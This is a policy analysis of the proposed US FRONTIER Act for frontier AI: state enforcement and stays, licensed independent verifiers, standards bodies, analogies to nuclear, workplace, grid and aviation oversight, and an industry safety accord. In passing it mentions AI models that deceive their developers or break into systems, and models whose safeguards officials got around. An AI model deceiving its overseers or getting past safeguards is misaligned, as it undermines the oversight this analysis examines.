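Most states that wanted one opt-in would presumably take both. But attorneys general would opt in "pursuant to" the Under Secretary's regulations, and the bill permits but does not require the Under Secretary to write those regulations and sets no deadline. An Under Secretary who never wrote them could argue that states had no way to opt in. A judge might let a state opt in by letter, since the statute grants the right, but getting that ruling could take months. A one-line default procedure in the bill would remove the problem.

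States would also get less information than the federal government. They would receive redacted copies of audits and verifiers' assessments, while the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General could demand the full assessments. A state that thought an assessment was redacted too heavily could ask the Under Secretary to review the redaction within 30 days. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary agrees, although an improper redaction would be a violation that the state could sue over.

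Information shared with states could also become public. The bill exempts verifiers' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act but doesn't mention state public-records laws. California exempts incident reports that developers file with its own emergency office, but that exemption doesn't clearly cover copies sent by the federal government. Other exemptions, such as those for trade secrets or open investigations, might cover them. Commerce would still have a fair reason to hesitate before sending descriptions of security flaws to dozens of state offices with different disclosure laws.

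A state can't easily sue over a missing incident report unless it knows the report is missing. The bill would help a little by letting members of the public, including employees, report incidents through the same confidential channel as developers. States that had opted in would receive those reports too. But the bill gives attorneys general no new power to demand documents before they sue, so they would have to rely on their own states' investigative laws.

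### A report that arrives 30 days late

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer's report to Commerce is due on March 1, but the developer sends it on April 1. The report is missing for 30 days, from March 2 through March 31. Each day counts as a separate violation with a maximum penalty of $1 million, so the developer faces up to $30 million. The bill lists no factors for setting the amount, so a judge could impose far less.

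A state attorney general who has opted in decides to sue. Before filing, the state must send written notice and a copy of its complaint to the U.S. Attorney General and the Under Secretary, or do so on the day it files if advance notice isn't feasible. There is no waiting period. The state sues on April 5, probably in federal court, because a general statute gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over penalties under acts of Congress.

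For the next 40 days the state controls the case. It chooses which claims to make, which documents to demand and whether to settle. The U.S. Attorney General may intervene and can then be heard on every issue and file an appeal, but intervening doesn't put the Justice Department in charge.

On May 15 the Justice Department files its own suit over the same 30 days. The court must then pause the state's case, and the Justice Department makes the decisions. The bill gives the state no matching right to join the federal case, so it would have to ask the judge for permission under the ordinary rules of court.

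| What happens to the federal case | What happens to the state's case | Most that the state could still win |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department drops it without a ruling on the merits | It resumes | $30 million |
| A court decides it after a trial | It almost certainly ends | Nothing |
| The parties settle for $300,000 in a binding judgment | It probably ends | Nothing |
| The parties settle, but the dismissal leaves the claim open | It resumes | $30 million |
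| It covers only the first 10 days of the delay | It continues for the other 20 | $20 million |
| It drags on for years | It stays paused | Nothing until the federal case ends |

The two settlements in the table differ only in their legal form. The pause lifts if the court dismisses the federal case "without a binding resolution on the merits," a phrase the bill doesn't define. Any competent lawyer for the developer would therefore insist on a binding settlement to keep the pause in place. The developer would then pay one percent of the maximum, and the state could do little except ask the judge to reject the deal, which judges seldom do when the federal government has agreed to it.

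Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because without one a developer might have to defend two trials over the same penalty, and two judges might read the same duty differently. But the FRONTIER Act goes further than the children's privacy law, which blocks new state suits while a federal one is pending but has no clause that pauses state suits already under way. The bill also doesn't limit how long the pause can last, so an administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and not pursue it. This worry is plausible because the Justice Department already has a task force for suing states over their AI laws. The sponsors' summary mentions that states can enforce the act but leaves out the pause.

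A time limit would fix much of this. For example, the pause could end after six months unless the judge found that the federal case was progressing. The state could also have a right to be heard on any settlement. Even under the present text, a state suit would have some value because it would force the Justice Department either to take up the matter publicly or to let the state continue.

States would also have a reason to file quickly. Once a federal suit is pending, a state that hasn't sued can't do so, and the usual time limit for federal penalties is five years. A long federal case that ended without a ruling could leave a slow state with no claim, while a state that had filed first would keep its place. (The clause in section 4 that blocks new state suits refers to the wrong subparagraph, the one about state actions. Section 5 has the right reference, so a judge would probably read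 past the mistake.)

The Future of Privacy Forum suggested that the same daily penalties in the June draft might be weaker than state law, because the states don't clearly cap the penalty for a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But for a single late report, the federal maximum looks much higher. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation and doesn't count each day separately, so a California judge could well treat the whole delay as one violation.

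The bill does not say who keeps the penalties, though Congress could settle this by adding one sentence. If the Justice Department wins a case, the penalty goes to the Treasury under general law. If a state wins, the state would claim the penalty, and the federal government could respond that a penalty under a federal statute belongs to the United States unless Congress provides otherwise. The bill also does not let a successful state recover its lawyers' fees. A case about how a developer guards its model weights would need expensive experts, and a small state might not start one without knowing whether it could keep anything it won.

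### When a state accepts a federal standard

California's SB 53 lets a developer meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal text that the Office of Emergency Services has designated. The text must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and the developer must declare to the office that it intends to follow it. After that, a developer that fails to meet the federal standard also violates state law. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the text no longer qualifies, which protects the state if the federal government weakens its standard.

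The provision, however, covers only the section on incident reports, so California would still require a developer's published framework, model reports and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the state emergency office's (Cal OES) page for these filings, quotes the duty to send the summaries.

A cautious developer might prefer to report the same facts separately to each government rather than use the provision. Suppose that California designates a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and a developer that has declared its intent to follow the rule reports an incident after five days. The report would have met California's own 15-day deadline, but it is now two days late under both systems. If the federal penalty matched the FRONTIER Act's, the developer could owe up to $2 million to the federal government and $1 million to California.

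California does not appear to have designated any federal standard so far, and it has had little to designate. No federal statute requires frontier developers as such to report safety incidents. The White House's October directive called for immediate disclosure but set no detailed standard, and CISA's pending rule covers cyber incidents, so it would not apply to a model that deceives its own developer. The FRONTIER Act would be the natural candidate, but its preemption clause would probably cancel California's reporting duty, leaving nothing for the federal rule to satisfy. The designation provision would be more useful if Congress passed a federal floor, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose.

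SB 53 also lets California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services send incident reports to the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and national security. These reports may be one of the federal government's better sources of information on AI incidents as long as it has no reporting law of its own.

### Three older partnerships

The FRONTIER Act would give states a role in court but not in inspecting developers or setting standards. Congress has given states much larger roles in other fields, and there are decades of evaluations of those arrangements.

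In 1959 Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission give willing states responsibility for regulating most radioactive materials used in hospitals, factories and laboratories. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now runs this program and still regulates reactors itself. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, lets states run their own inspections and pays up to half the cost. Under the Clean Air Act, only California may set its own emission standards for new cars, if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver, and other states may adopt standards identical to California's.

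| Program | States taking part | What a state must show | How Washington checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC Agreement States | 39 by 2024 | Its program is adequate to protect health and compatible with the federal one | A team of federal and state reviewers visits about every four years |
| OSHA state plans | 21 states and Puerto Rico; six more states and the U.S. Virgin Islands cover government workers only | Its program is "at least as effective" as OSHA's | OSHA writes a monitoring report each year |
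| Clean Air Act waiver | California, with about 17 others that have copied some of its rules | Its standards, taken together, protect at least as well as the federal ones | The EPA decides on new standards before California may enforce them |

The evidence on Agreement States doesn't favor either level of government. In 2007, GAO investigators invented a company and obtained a real license for radioactive material from the NRC within 28 days. They dropped a second application, to an Agreement State, after officials there said they would visit the company first. GAO tried again in 2016 with three fake companies. Two failed, and the third got a license from an Agreement State. The NRC can also put a weak state program on probation instead of taking the work back, as it did with Georgia's in 2013.

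OSHA has had more trouble evaluating its state partners. In 2011 the Labor Department's inspector general found that OSHA had not determined whether state plans were at least as effective as its own program. GAO reported in 2013 that states had difficulty hiring and keeping inspectors. State enforcement had already failed in 1991, when a fire at a chicken-processing plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers behind locked or blocked doors. State inspectors had never visited the plant in its eleven years of operation. OSHA then took back part of enforcement in North Carolina for several years.

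OSHA's strongest threat is to withdraw its approval of a state's plan, but it would then have to find inspectors for the whole state. In 2022 it proposed to revoke the final approval of Arizona's plan, after what it described as a decade of falling behind federal standards, and dropped the proposal the next year when Arizona caught up. States with their own plans have also adopted rules before OSHA did. California adopted a rule on outdoor heat in 2005, and OSHA didn't propose a national one until 2024.

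The Clean Air Act waiver has the best record of producing new standards. The National Research Council concluded in *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) that California had served as a testing ground for emission controls, much as Congress intended. Other states can adopt California's standards but can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets.

The waiver is vulnerable because the federal government can take it back. The EPA refused one for greenhouse gases in 2008 and granted it in 2009, then withdrew a later version in 2019 and restored it in 2022. On June 12, 2025, Trump signed three resolutions of Congress that canceled waivers for California's rules on electric cars and on trucks. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute for canceling agency rules, although GAO and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that a waiver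 wasn't a rule under that statute. California and ten other states sued the same day. The resolutions did more lasting damage than the EPA's own reversals because they also bar the agency from approving substantially the same waivers again unless Congress passes a new law.

### What would suit frontier AI

The Agreement State model depends on having many companies to regulate. The states in that program oversee roughly 16,000 licenses, or about 400 each, enough to keep a trained staff busy. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that the bill focuses on a "handful of companies." Most states have no frontier developer, and even a well-funded state office would see too few cases to become good at the work.

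The OSHA test would also be hard to apply to AI because catastrophic incidents are rare, so a regulator could be careless for years without any visible result. OSHA can count inspections, injuries and deaths, and it still struggled to say whether a state program was as effective as the federal one. If Congress asked Commerce to certify state AI programs as "at least as effective," Commerce would probably end up judging them by their staffing and deadlines.

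The California waiver is a better model. Congress could let one state with expertise set stricter safety duties and let other states adopt them word for word. Developers would then face at most two sets of rules, which would address much of the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, and the country would keep a second regulator in case the federal one was weak. California is the obvious choice because so many developers are there, though companies would object that the waiver gives the strictest state a national role. The experience of 2025 suggests that Congress should write the permission into the AI statute. An agency then couldn't withdraw it after an election, though Congress could still repeal it.

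Some smaller features would transfer easily. The NRC's review teams include staff from other states, who also receive training through each visit. Federal funding for half the cost of each state program would be affordable if only two or three states ran one. Probation would also be a useful middle step for Commerce.

States need a separate arrangement for classified evidence. Even where a state has taken over regulating radioactive materials, federal law leaves national defense matters to the NRC. The FRONTIER Act similarly lets only the U.S. Attorney General enforce emergency orders, which is sensible because an order might rest on intelligence that no state could show a judge. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors security clearances for some state officials. With clearances, a few lawyers in California and New York could learn whether a secret test result contradicted a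 developer's public statements, though they would still need unclassified evidence to bring a case.

### States acting together

Because there are so few developers, states would often be investigating the same company, which attorneys general are used to doing. In a typical multistate case, a few offices lead the investigation and negotiate, while the rest lend staff and join the settlement. In 1998, 46 states settled with the largest tobacco companies for about $206 billion over 25 years. In 2018, all 50 states and the District of Columbia obtained $148 million from Uber, which had hidden a data breach.

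State attorneys general have begun to use their general legal powers to influence AI safety. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring after it made a series of commitments. One commitment lets a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent halt the release of a model, which is more than any state frontier law requires. Both offices relied on their ordinary power over charities, and the FRONTIER Act would leave general laws of this kind in place. But few other frontier developers began as charities, so this method won't often work.

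The FRONTIER Act has no rule for cases where several states sue over the same violation. Its cap applies to each violation, so ten states probably couldn't collect $300 million for the 30-day delay. They could file one joint complaint and agree on shares. If they sued separately, the developer might settle with the most accommodating state and then argue that the settlement resolved every state's claim, since all ten had sought the same federal penalty. States would be wise to sign an agreement before the first incident on who leads and who must approve a settlement.

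Politics limits state enforcement. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and an attorney general who wants to attract AI companies might decline to join a case against one. Still, suits and warnings against companies often have bipartisan support. In December 2025, more than forty attorneys general wrote jointly to AI companies about chatbots that encourage delusions or harm children.

States can also share routine supervision. In 2020 state financial regulators introduced a single joint examination for the largest national payments companies, replacing separate examinations by many states. California, New York and Illinois could do the same with safety frameworks, using a joint team to compare each developer's framework with its incident reports and the results of the Illinois audits. They would first need a confidentiality agreement and possibly amendments to their statutes, but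 they wouldn't need permission from Congress to read the published documents together.

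## What private standards bodies and licensed verifiers do

If the FRONTIER Act became law, the Commerce Department and the states would get much of their information about the largest developers from reports by licensed private verifiers. Private standards committees would probably supply many of the methods the verifiers use. American regulators have relied on both kinds of body for decades, with mixed results.

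### How a private standard becomes binding

The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA) requires federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. In those cases an agency may write its own standard, but its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget. To qualify under that office's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, a body must have an open process that balances the interests involved and allows appeals. Consensus means general agreement, so a standard can pass even if a few members object.

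A private standard becomes law through incorporation by reference. The agency proposes a rule that names the standard, takes comments, and then issues a final rule requiring companies to follow the standard. The Under Secretary could do this for the security of model weights by requiring developers to meet ISO/IEC 27001, an existing information security standard. The rule would need only a sentence or two, because the detail is in the standard.

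When a federal agency adopts a private committee's standard in a regulation, it has to name a particular edition. If the committee later improves the standard, the old edition remains the law until the agency completes another rule-making. Some federal workplace safety rules still cite standards from the 1960s. Requiring a particular edition prevents a private committee from changing federal law by itself, but it suits slow-moving technologies much better than AI.

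People may also have to pay to read standards that have been incorporated into law, because standards bodies own the copyright in their texts and sell copies. The federal rules require only that an incorporated standard be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that a nonprofit could post incorporated standards online for free, which helped the public but worried standards bodies that depend on sales.

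### From NIST's framework to an international committee

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gained legal force in a different way. Congress ordered it in a law enacted in January 2021, and NIST published it in January 2023 after workshops and two public drafts. It sorts an organization's work on AI risk into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Anyone could comment, but NIST decided the final text, so the framework is a government document, not a consensus standard under the circular.

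A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives the framework some legal weight. A company accused of breaking the law can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially followed NIST's companion document on generative AI. The law refers to the latest version of that document, whereas a federal rule would be tied to a specific edition. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A similar edit to the companion document could change what counts as a defense in Texas without a vote by the state legislature.

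Since 2025 NIST has also tried to speed up the private process with a pilot project called Zero Drafts. NIST collects ideas from the public, writes an early text and gives it to a standards body, which may change anything in it. The first topics included documenting models and datasets and testing AI systems. Starting with a decent draft could save a committee months of work, though its members still have to agree on the text.

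The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each member country has one vote. A draft standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years, so a committee that began work on a test when a frontier model came out would finish long after the developer had replaced the model.

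The American National Standards Institute, a private nonprofit, holds the U.S. seat. A committee called INCITS/AI works out the American position. A trade association that represents large technology companies administers INCITS. The committee is open to any American organization with a stake in the subject if it pays the annual fee and can spare someone for years of meetings. Technology companies, consultants and firms that sell certification can usually justify the expense, and NIST sends staff. A patients' group or a small university laboratory seldom can, so the people a bad standard would harm are mostly absent.

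A vote on a private standard can depend on who attends. In 1980 makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model electrical code. The proposal to allow it failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to the steel companies' campaign.

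The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization manages AI. An auditor can certify that a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records, but the standard sets no limits on a model's capabilities. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, and seventeen months later Commerce restricted two of its models after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards. A well-organized company can still release a model with a serious flaw, so frontier safety needs standards for testing the models themselves, but such standards hardly exist yet.

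### Audits and verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would therefore require large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, and very large ones to also use an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, the audit covers only whether a developer complies with its chosen framework, while an IVO judges whether its safety practices are adequate. A developer whose framework promised little could pass the audit easily.

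An applicant for an IVO license would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe corrections, and who would do the work, according to the bill text on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website. The Under Secretary could grant the license only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Conflict-of-interest rules would require IVOs to report their funding sources and audit their own staff and leaders.

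The verifiers would propose the tests, and Commerce would approve or reject them. This makes sense while nobody agrees on the right tests, because several verifiers could try different methods. But two developers might then face quite different standards. The Under Secretary could limit the differences by setting minimum requirements for all assessments.

An IVO has to judge "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion incident has an expected loss of $1 billion, so it would apparently pass if its expected benefits were $5 billion. The bill gives no method for comparing deaths with profits, and doesn't specify whose benefits count or over what period. The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.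 Engineers can estimate some of the probabilities, but how much danger the public should accept is a political question. The Under Secretary ought to answer it in the rules before verifiers start answering it case by case.

### One assessment, step by step

An IVO would choose how often to report, but would have to report at least every six months. Suppose it delivers a report on March 1, 2029, and everyone uses all the time allowed.

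| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 1 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time |
| 14 | March 15 | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or will do, about the recommended corrections |
| 21 | March 22 | The IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 30 | March 31 | The developer sends Commerce the main findings and the opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
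| | September 1 | The next report is due |

Sending the report to the developer and Commerce at the same time is a good safeguard, because the developer can't ask for a softer version before Commerce sees it. The IVO sends its day 21 opinion only to the developer, which then has nine days to pass it on. Commerce would learn of the opinion sooner if the IVO sent it to both of them too.

New information can start a shorter cycle. If an IVO determines that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The developer then has seven days to reply, and the IVO has seven more to give its opinion. The whole response must reach Commerce within 21 days after the developer receives the report. If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours of that determination. An IVO could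 therefore delay the deadline by repeatedly requesting more tests before it decides.

A developer that missed the deadline for its reply could owe up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to make the corrections. A developer could reply on time with a weak plan, receive an opinion that the plan was inadequate, and forward that opinion to Commerce without breaking the law. Publication would embarrass the developer, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order if the danger was imminent. For a serious danger that wasn't imminent, the bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action," but its penalty clause for IVO assessments covers violations of specific parts of the statute and doesn't mention those rules. The sponsors could fix this by adding a duty to correct and letting developers appeal to Commerce if they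 think the IVO is wrong.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The developer would choose its own verifier. The bill requires it to "retain" a licensed IVO and doesn't specify who pays, so the developer presumably would. For yearly audits, the bill itself bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, it leaves such matters to the Under Secretary's rules, although an IVO's work matters more.

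Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the start of a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition could produce better tests and lower prices. But the customers would be the companies under examination, which may prefer a verifier that finds few problems. The market would also be small. If five developers qualified and three IVOs shared their business equally, losing one client would cost an IVO 60 percent of its income.

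Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest, because the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings. The commission Congress set up to study the 2008 financial crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. A collapse in house prices explains some of those downgrades, so the figure doesn't show how much the payments influenced the ratings.

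An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives cleaner evidence. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which auditors were allocated by lot, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that a sample of their measurements would be repeated. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. The result is probably more worrying for AI, because judging a frontier model is far harder than measuring smoke and a lenient judgment would be harder to catch.

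The FRONTIER Act already allows a version of the repeated measurements, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and could presumably ask for a different IVO. Assigning IVOs by lot would need new text, as would a central fund, which could be financed by a levy on the very large developers. With only a few qualified IVOs, a random draw might send a biology specialist to a developer whose main problem was hacking, so the Under Secretary might do better to choose the assignments and rotate them every few years.

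Trahan's November revision may change who picks the verifier, but until its full text appears, the July bill contains the only statutory wording on this point.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed federally funded research centers as assessors for the NSA's process. Most of these centers probably couldn't sell their services to a developer as independent verification organizations (IVOs), because their contracts restrict outside work. They would fit more easily into a system in which the government assigned and paid the verifier.

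The companies seem comfortable with outside review. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan, though OpenAI would be one of the companies under review. A company that expects to pass has good reasons to support audits that its rivals must also undergo, but less reason to support them if someone else chooses the auditor.

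### When a verifier gets it wrong

The bill would protect IVOs from almost every lawsuit over a catastrophe. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for property damage, even if it had lied. A person who was seriously injured, or the representative of someone who died, could sue only for willful misconduct and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. The plaintiff couldn't demand the IVO's documents until the judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss. An IVO that had followed the statute and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations would not be liable as a matter of law.

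There is an argument for giving verifiers some immunity. A catastrophe, as the bill defines it, can involve a billion dollars of damage or dozens of deaths, and no small testing firm could pay such a judgment or easily buy insurance against it. Without protection, the firms with the best technical staff might stay out of the market. But the July text grants more immunity than is needed to solve this problem. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance up to a fixed amount, would keep verifiers in business and still give them a financial reason to be careful.

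The main remaining sanction is loss of the license. The Under Secretary must revoke it if models that an IVO verified turn out not to have had acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception encourages IVOs to list every weakness they can think of, which may make the most important recommendations hard to find, though their wish to keep the client is a reason to list fewer.

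The bill also prohibits an IVO from knowingly making misleading statements in a report, but sets no fine for doing so. The general federal law against false statements to the government would presumably cover the worst cases.

### The electric grid

In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Utilities had broken reliability rules, which were voluntary at the time. Congress responded in 2005 by having a private body draft the rules and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) make them binding. FERC chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to draft them.

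The industry votes on NERC's standards in ten segments, which include transmission companies, generators and large customers. A standard needs a two-thirds weighted majority to pass. FERC can then approve the standard or return it. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it can't rewrite the text itself. Electricity users pay for NERC through charges that FERC approves, so no utility can withhold its fee after an unwelcome finding.

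FERC used its powers from the beginning. In March 2007 it approved 83 of the first 107 standards that NERC submitted, and told NERC to improve 56 of those 83. NERC, though a private body, can also penalize companies. In 2019 it proposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards by a company that the press identified as Duke Energy.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, can work quickly when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets a deadline. After gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a California substation in 2013, FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to produce a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November.

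The process worked much worse for cold weather. In February 2011 power plants in Texas and the Southwest froze, and staff from FERC and NERC recommended better protection for them, but the industry relied on voluntary guidelines. In February 2021 plants in Texas froze again on a larger scale, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. That August, more than ten years after the first warning, FERC approved the first binding standards on preparing plants for cold weather. FERC could have ordered a standard at any time. The industry had little reason to volunteer one because it would have had to pay for the insulation.

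### Boeing and the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its certification work to employees of aircraft makers, who check designs on the FAA's behalf while the manufacturer pays their salaries. This saves money and uses engineers who know the aircraft well, and American aviation had an excellent safety record for decades under such arrangements.

On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and important FAA officials didn't know. Faulty sensor readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

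In an investigation that ended in September 2020, a House committee found that about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the unit that represented the FAA, while the FAA office overseeing them had about 45 people. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of the unit's members who responded said they felt undue pressure. The committee also found several cases in which members of the unit knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA. That December, Congress changed the law to require, among other things, that the FAA approve the unit's members individually, and to introduce penalties for managers who interfere with them.

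| | Grid standards | Boeing's FAA unit before 2020 | FRONTIER Act verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the private work | NERC, with industry votes | Boeing employees | Licensed outside organizations |
| Who chooses them | FERC | Boeing, under FAA procedures | The developer, from a licensed list |
| Who pays | Electricity users | Boeing | Not stated, presumably the developer |
| How the government can intervene | Return a standard or order a new one | Take back any task | Reject a plan, revoke a license or order another assessment |

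IVOs would be more independent than Boeing's unit, because their staff would work for a separate organization, but less independent than NERC, which no single utility can dismiss. Both older cases also suggest that legal power over a private body does little if the agency doesn't use it. The FAA could have examined MCAS itself, but it had too few people and didn't know what to ask. The Under Secretary's new office would start with no staff and within months would have to judge whether every element of an applicant's testing plan was adequate.

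### The constitutional limit

The Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the majority of coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised law that let private boards propose coal prices and a federal commission approve, reject or change them. Since then, the working rule has been that private bodies may help an agency if they are subordinate to it.

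The Court applied this rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided on June 27, 2025. Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimate to set the rate phone companies pay. Under the FCC's rules, the figures take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. An appeals court had found that the broad grant of power to the FCC, combined with the heavy reliance on a private company, was unconstitutional.

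The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the company gives advice while the FCC makes the decisions, and that two lawful arrangements don't become unlawful when Congress combines them. Under the ruling, an agency may rely heavily on private work as long as it keeps the final authority. The Court did not settle how much a private body may do in enforcement. In 2024 an appeals court struck down part of a law that lets a private authority investigate and punish violations in horse racing, on the ground that the FTC could review the cases only afterward. The justices sent that dispute back for reconsideration a few days after the FCC ruling.

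The July text's provisions for IVOs would probably survive a constitutional challenge. The Under Secretary approves IVOs' methods, the Secretary decides on emergency orders, and only government lawyers can sue for penalties. IVOs also wouldn't compete with the developers they assess, and private parties' power over their competitors was part of what troubled the Court in *Carter Coal*. A developer could object that an IVO may demand its internal records and that refusing carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the records must be reasonably necessary, and a judge would rule on that before anyone paid a penalty.

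The constitutional risk would grow if Congress made an IVO's corrections mandatory, since a private organization would then be giving companies legal orders. A right to appeal to the Under Secretary before an order took effect would answer most of that objection. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that the June draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over a model. A system in which private bodies only report is constitutionally safe because it leaves the hard decisions to officials, so it protects the public only if those officials act on the reports.

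### The September accord

While Congress considered licensed verifiers, the White House asked companies to arrange their own. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes calls for independent assessment from policymakers, industry leaders and advocates. On September 29, the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord that calls for it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

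The accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*, lists four layers of control that the signers promised:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical threats and on models that break into systems
- an internal team to confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems
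- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

As written, this resembles the FRONTIER Act's audit, and a company that kept all four promises would do more than California and New York require. But each company picks its own auditor, and no licensing office judges whether that auditor is competent or independent.

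Since the accord isn't legally binding, the government would have to rely on its purchasing power or an FTC suit for deception to enforce it. The promise to hire an outside auditor would be easier to use in such a suit than the accord's other promises, because whether the company hired one is a yes-or-no question.

Shareholders might be the most effective enforcers. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, lets shareholders sue directors who make no serious effort to monitor a central safety risk or who ignore clear warnings about it. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders argued that its board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. A Delaware judge let the case proceed, and the directors settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. An AI company that followed the accord would have a safety committee, which would have the auditors' reports.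 Directors who read a bad report and did nothing would have a weak defense. However, these suits are hard to win, and they compensate the company, not the people its product injured.

### The antitrust suit

The signers also agreed to meet regularly, which carries its own legal risk. Eleven days before the signing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

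The subscribers have to show that the companies made an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behavior by competitors isn't enough, and executives can say similar things in public because they hold similar views. Companies that ask the government to slow the whole industry are further protected because antitrust laws generally don't cover lobbying. But if the evidence showed a private deal to delay new models, the companies would be in serious trouble, because agreements between competitors to limit output are among the clearest antitrust violations and successful plaintiffs collect three times their losses.

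A good motive would be a weak antitrust defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court reasoned that if competition was dangerous, the association should make that argument to Congress. Frontier developers who believe that a race is unsafe are in much the same position.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The antitrust agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A company can still ask the Justice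 Department whether it would sue over a proposed plan, but a favorable answer doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

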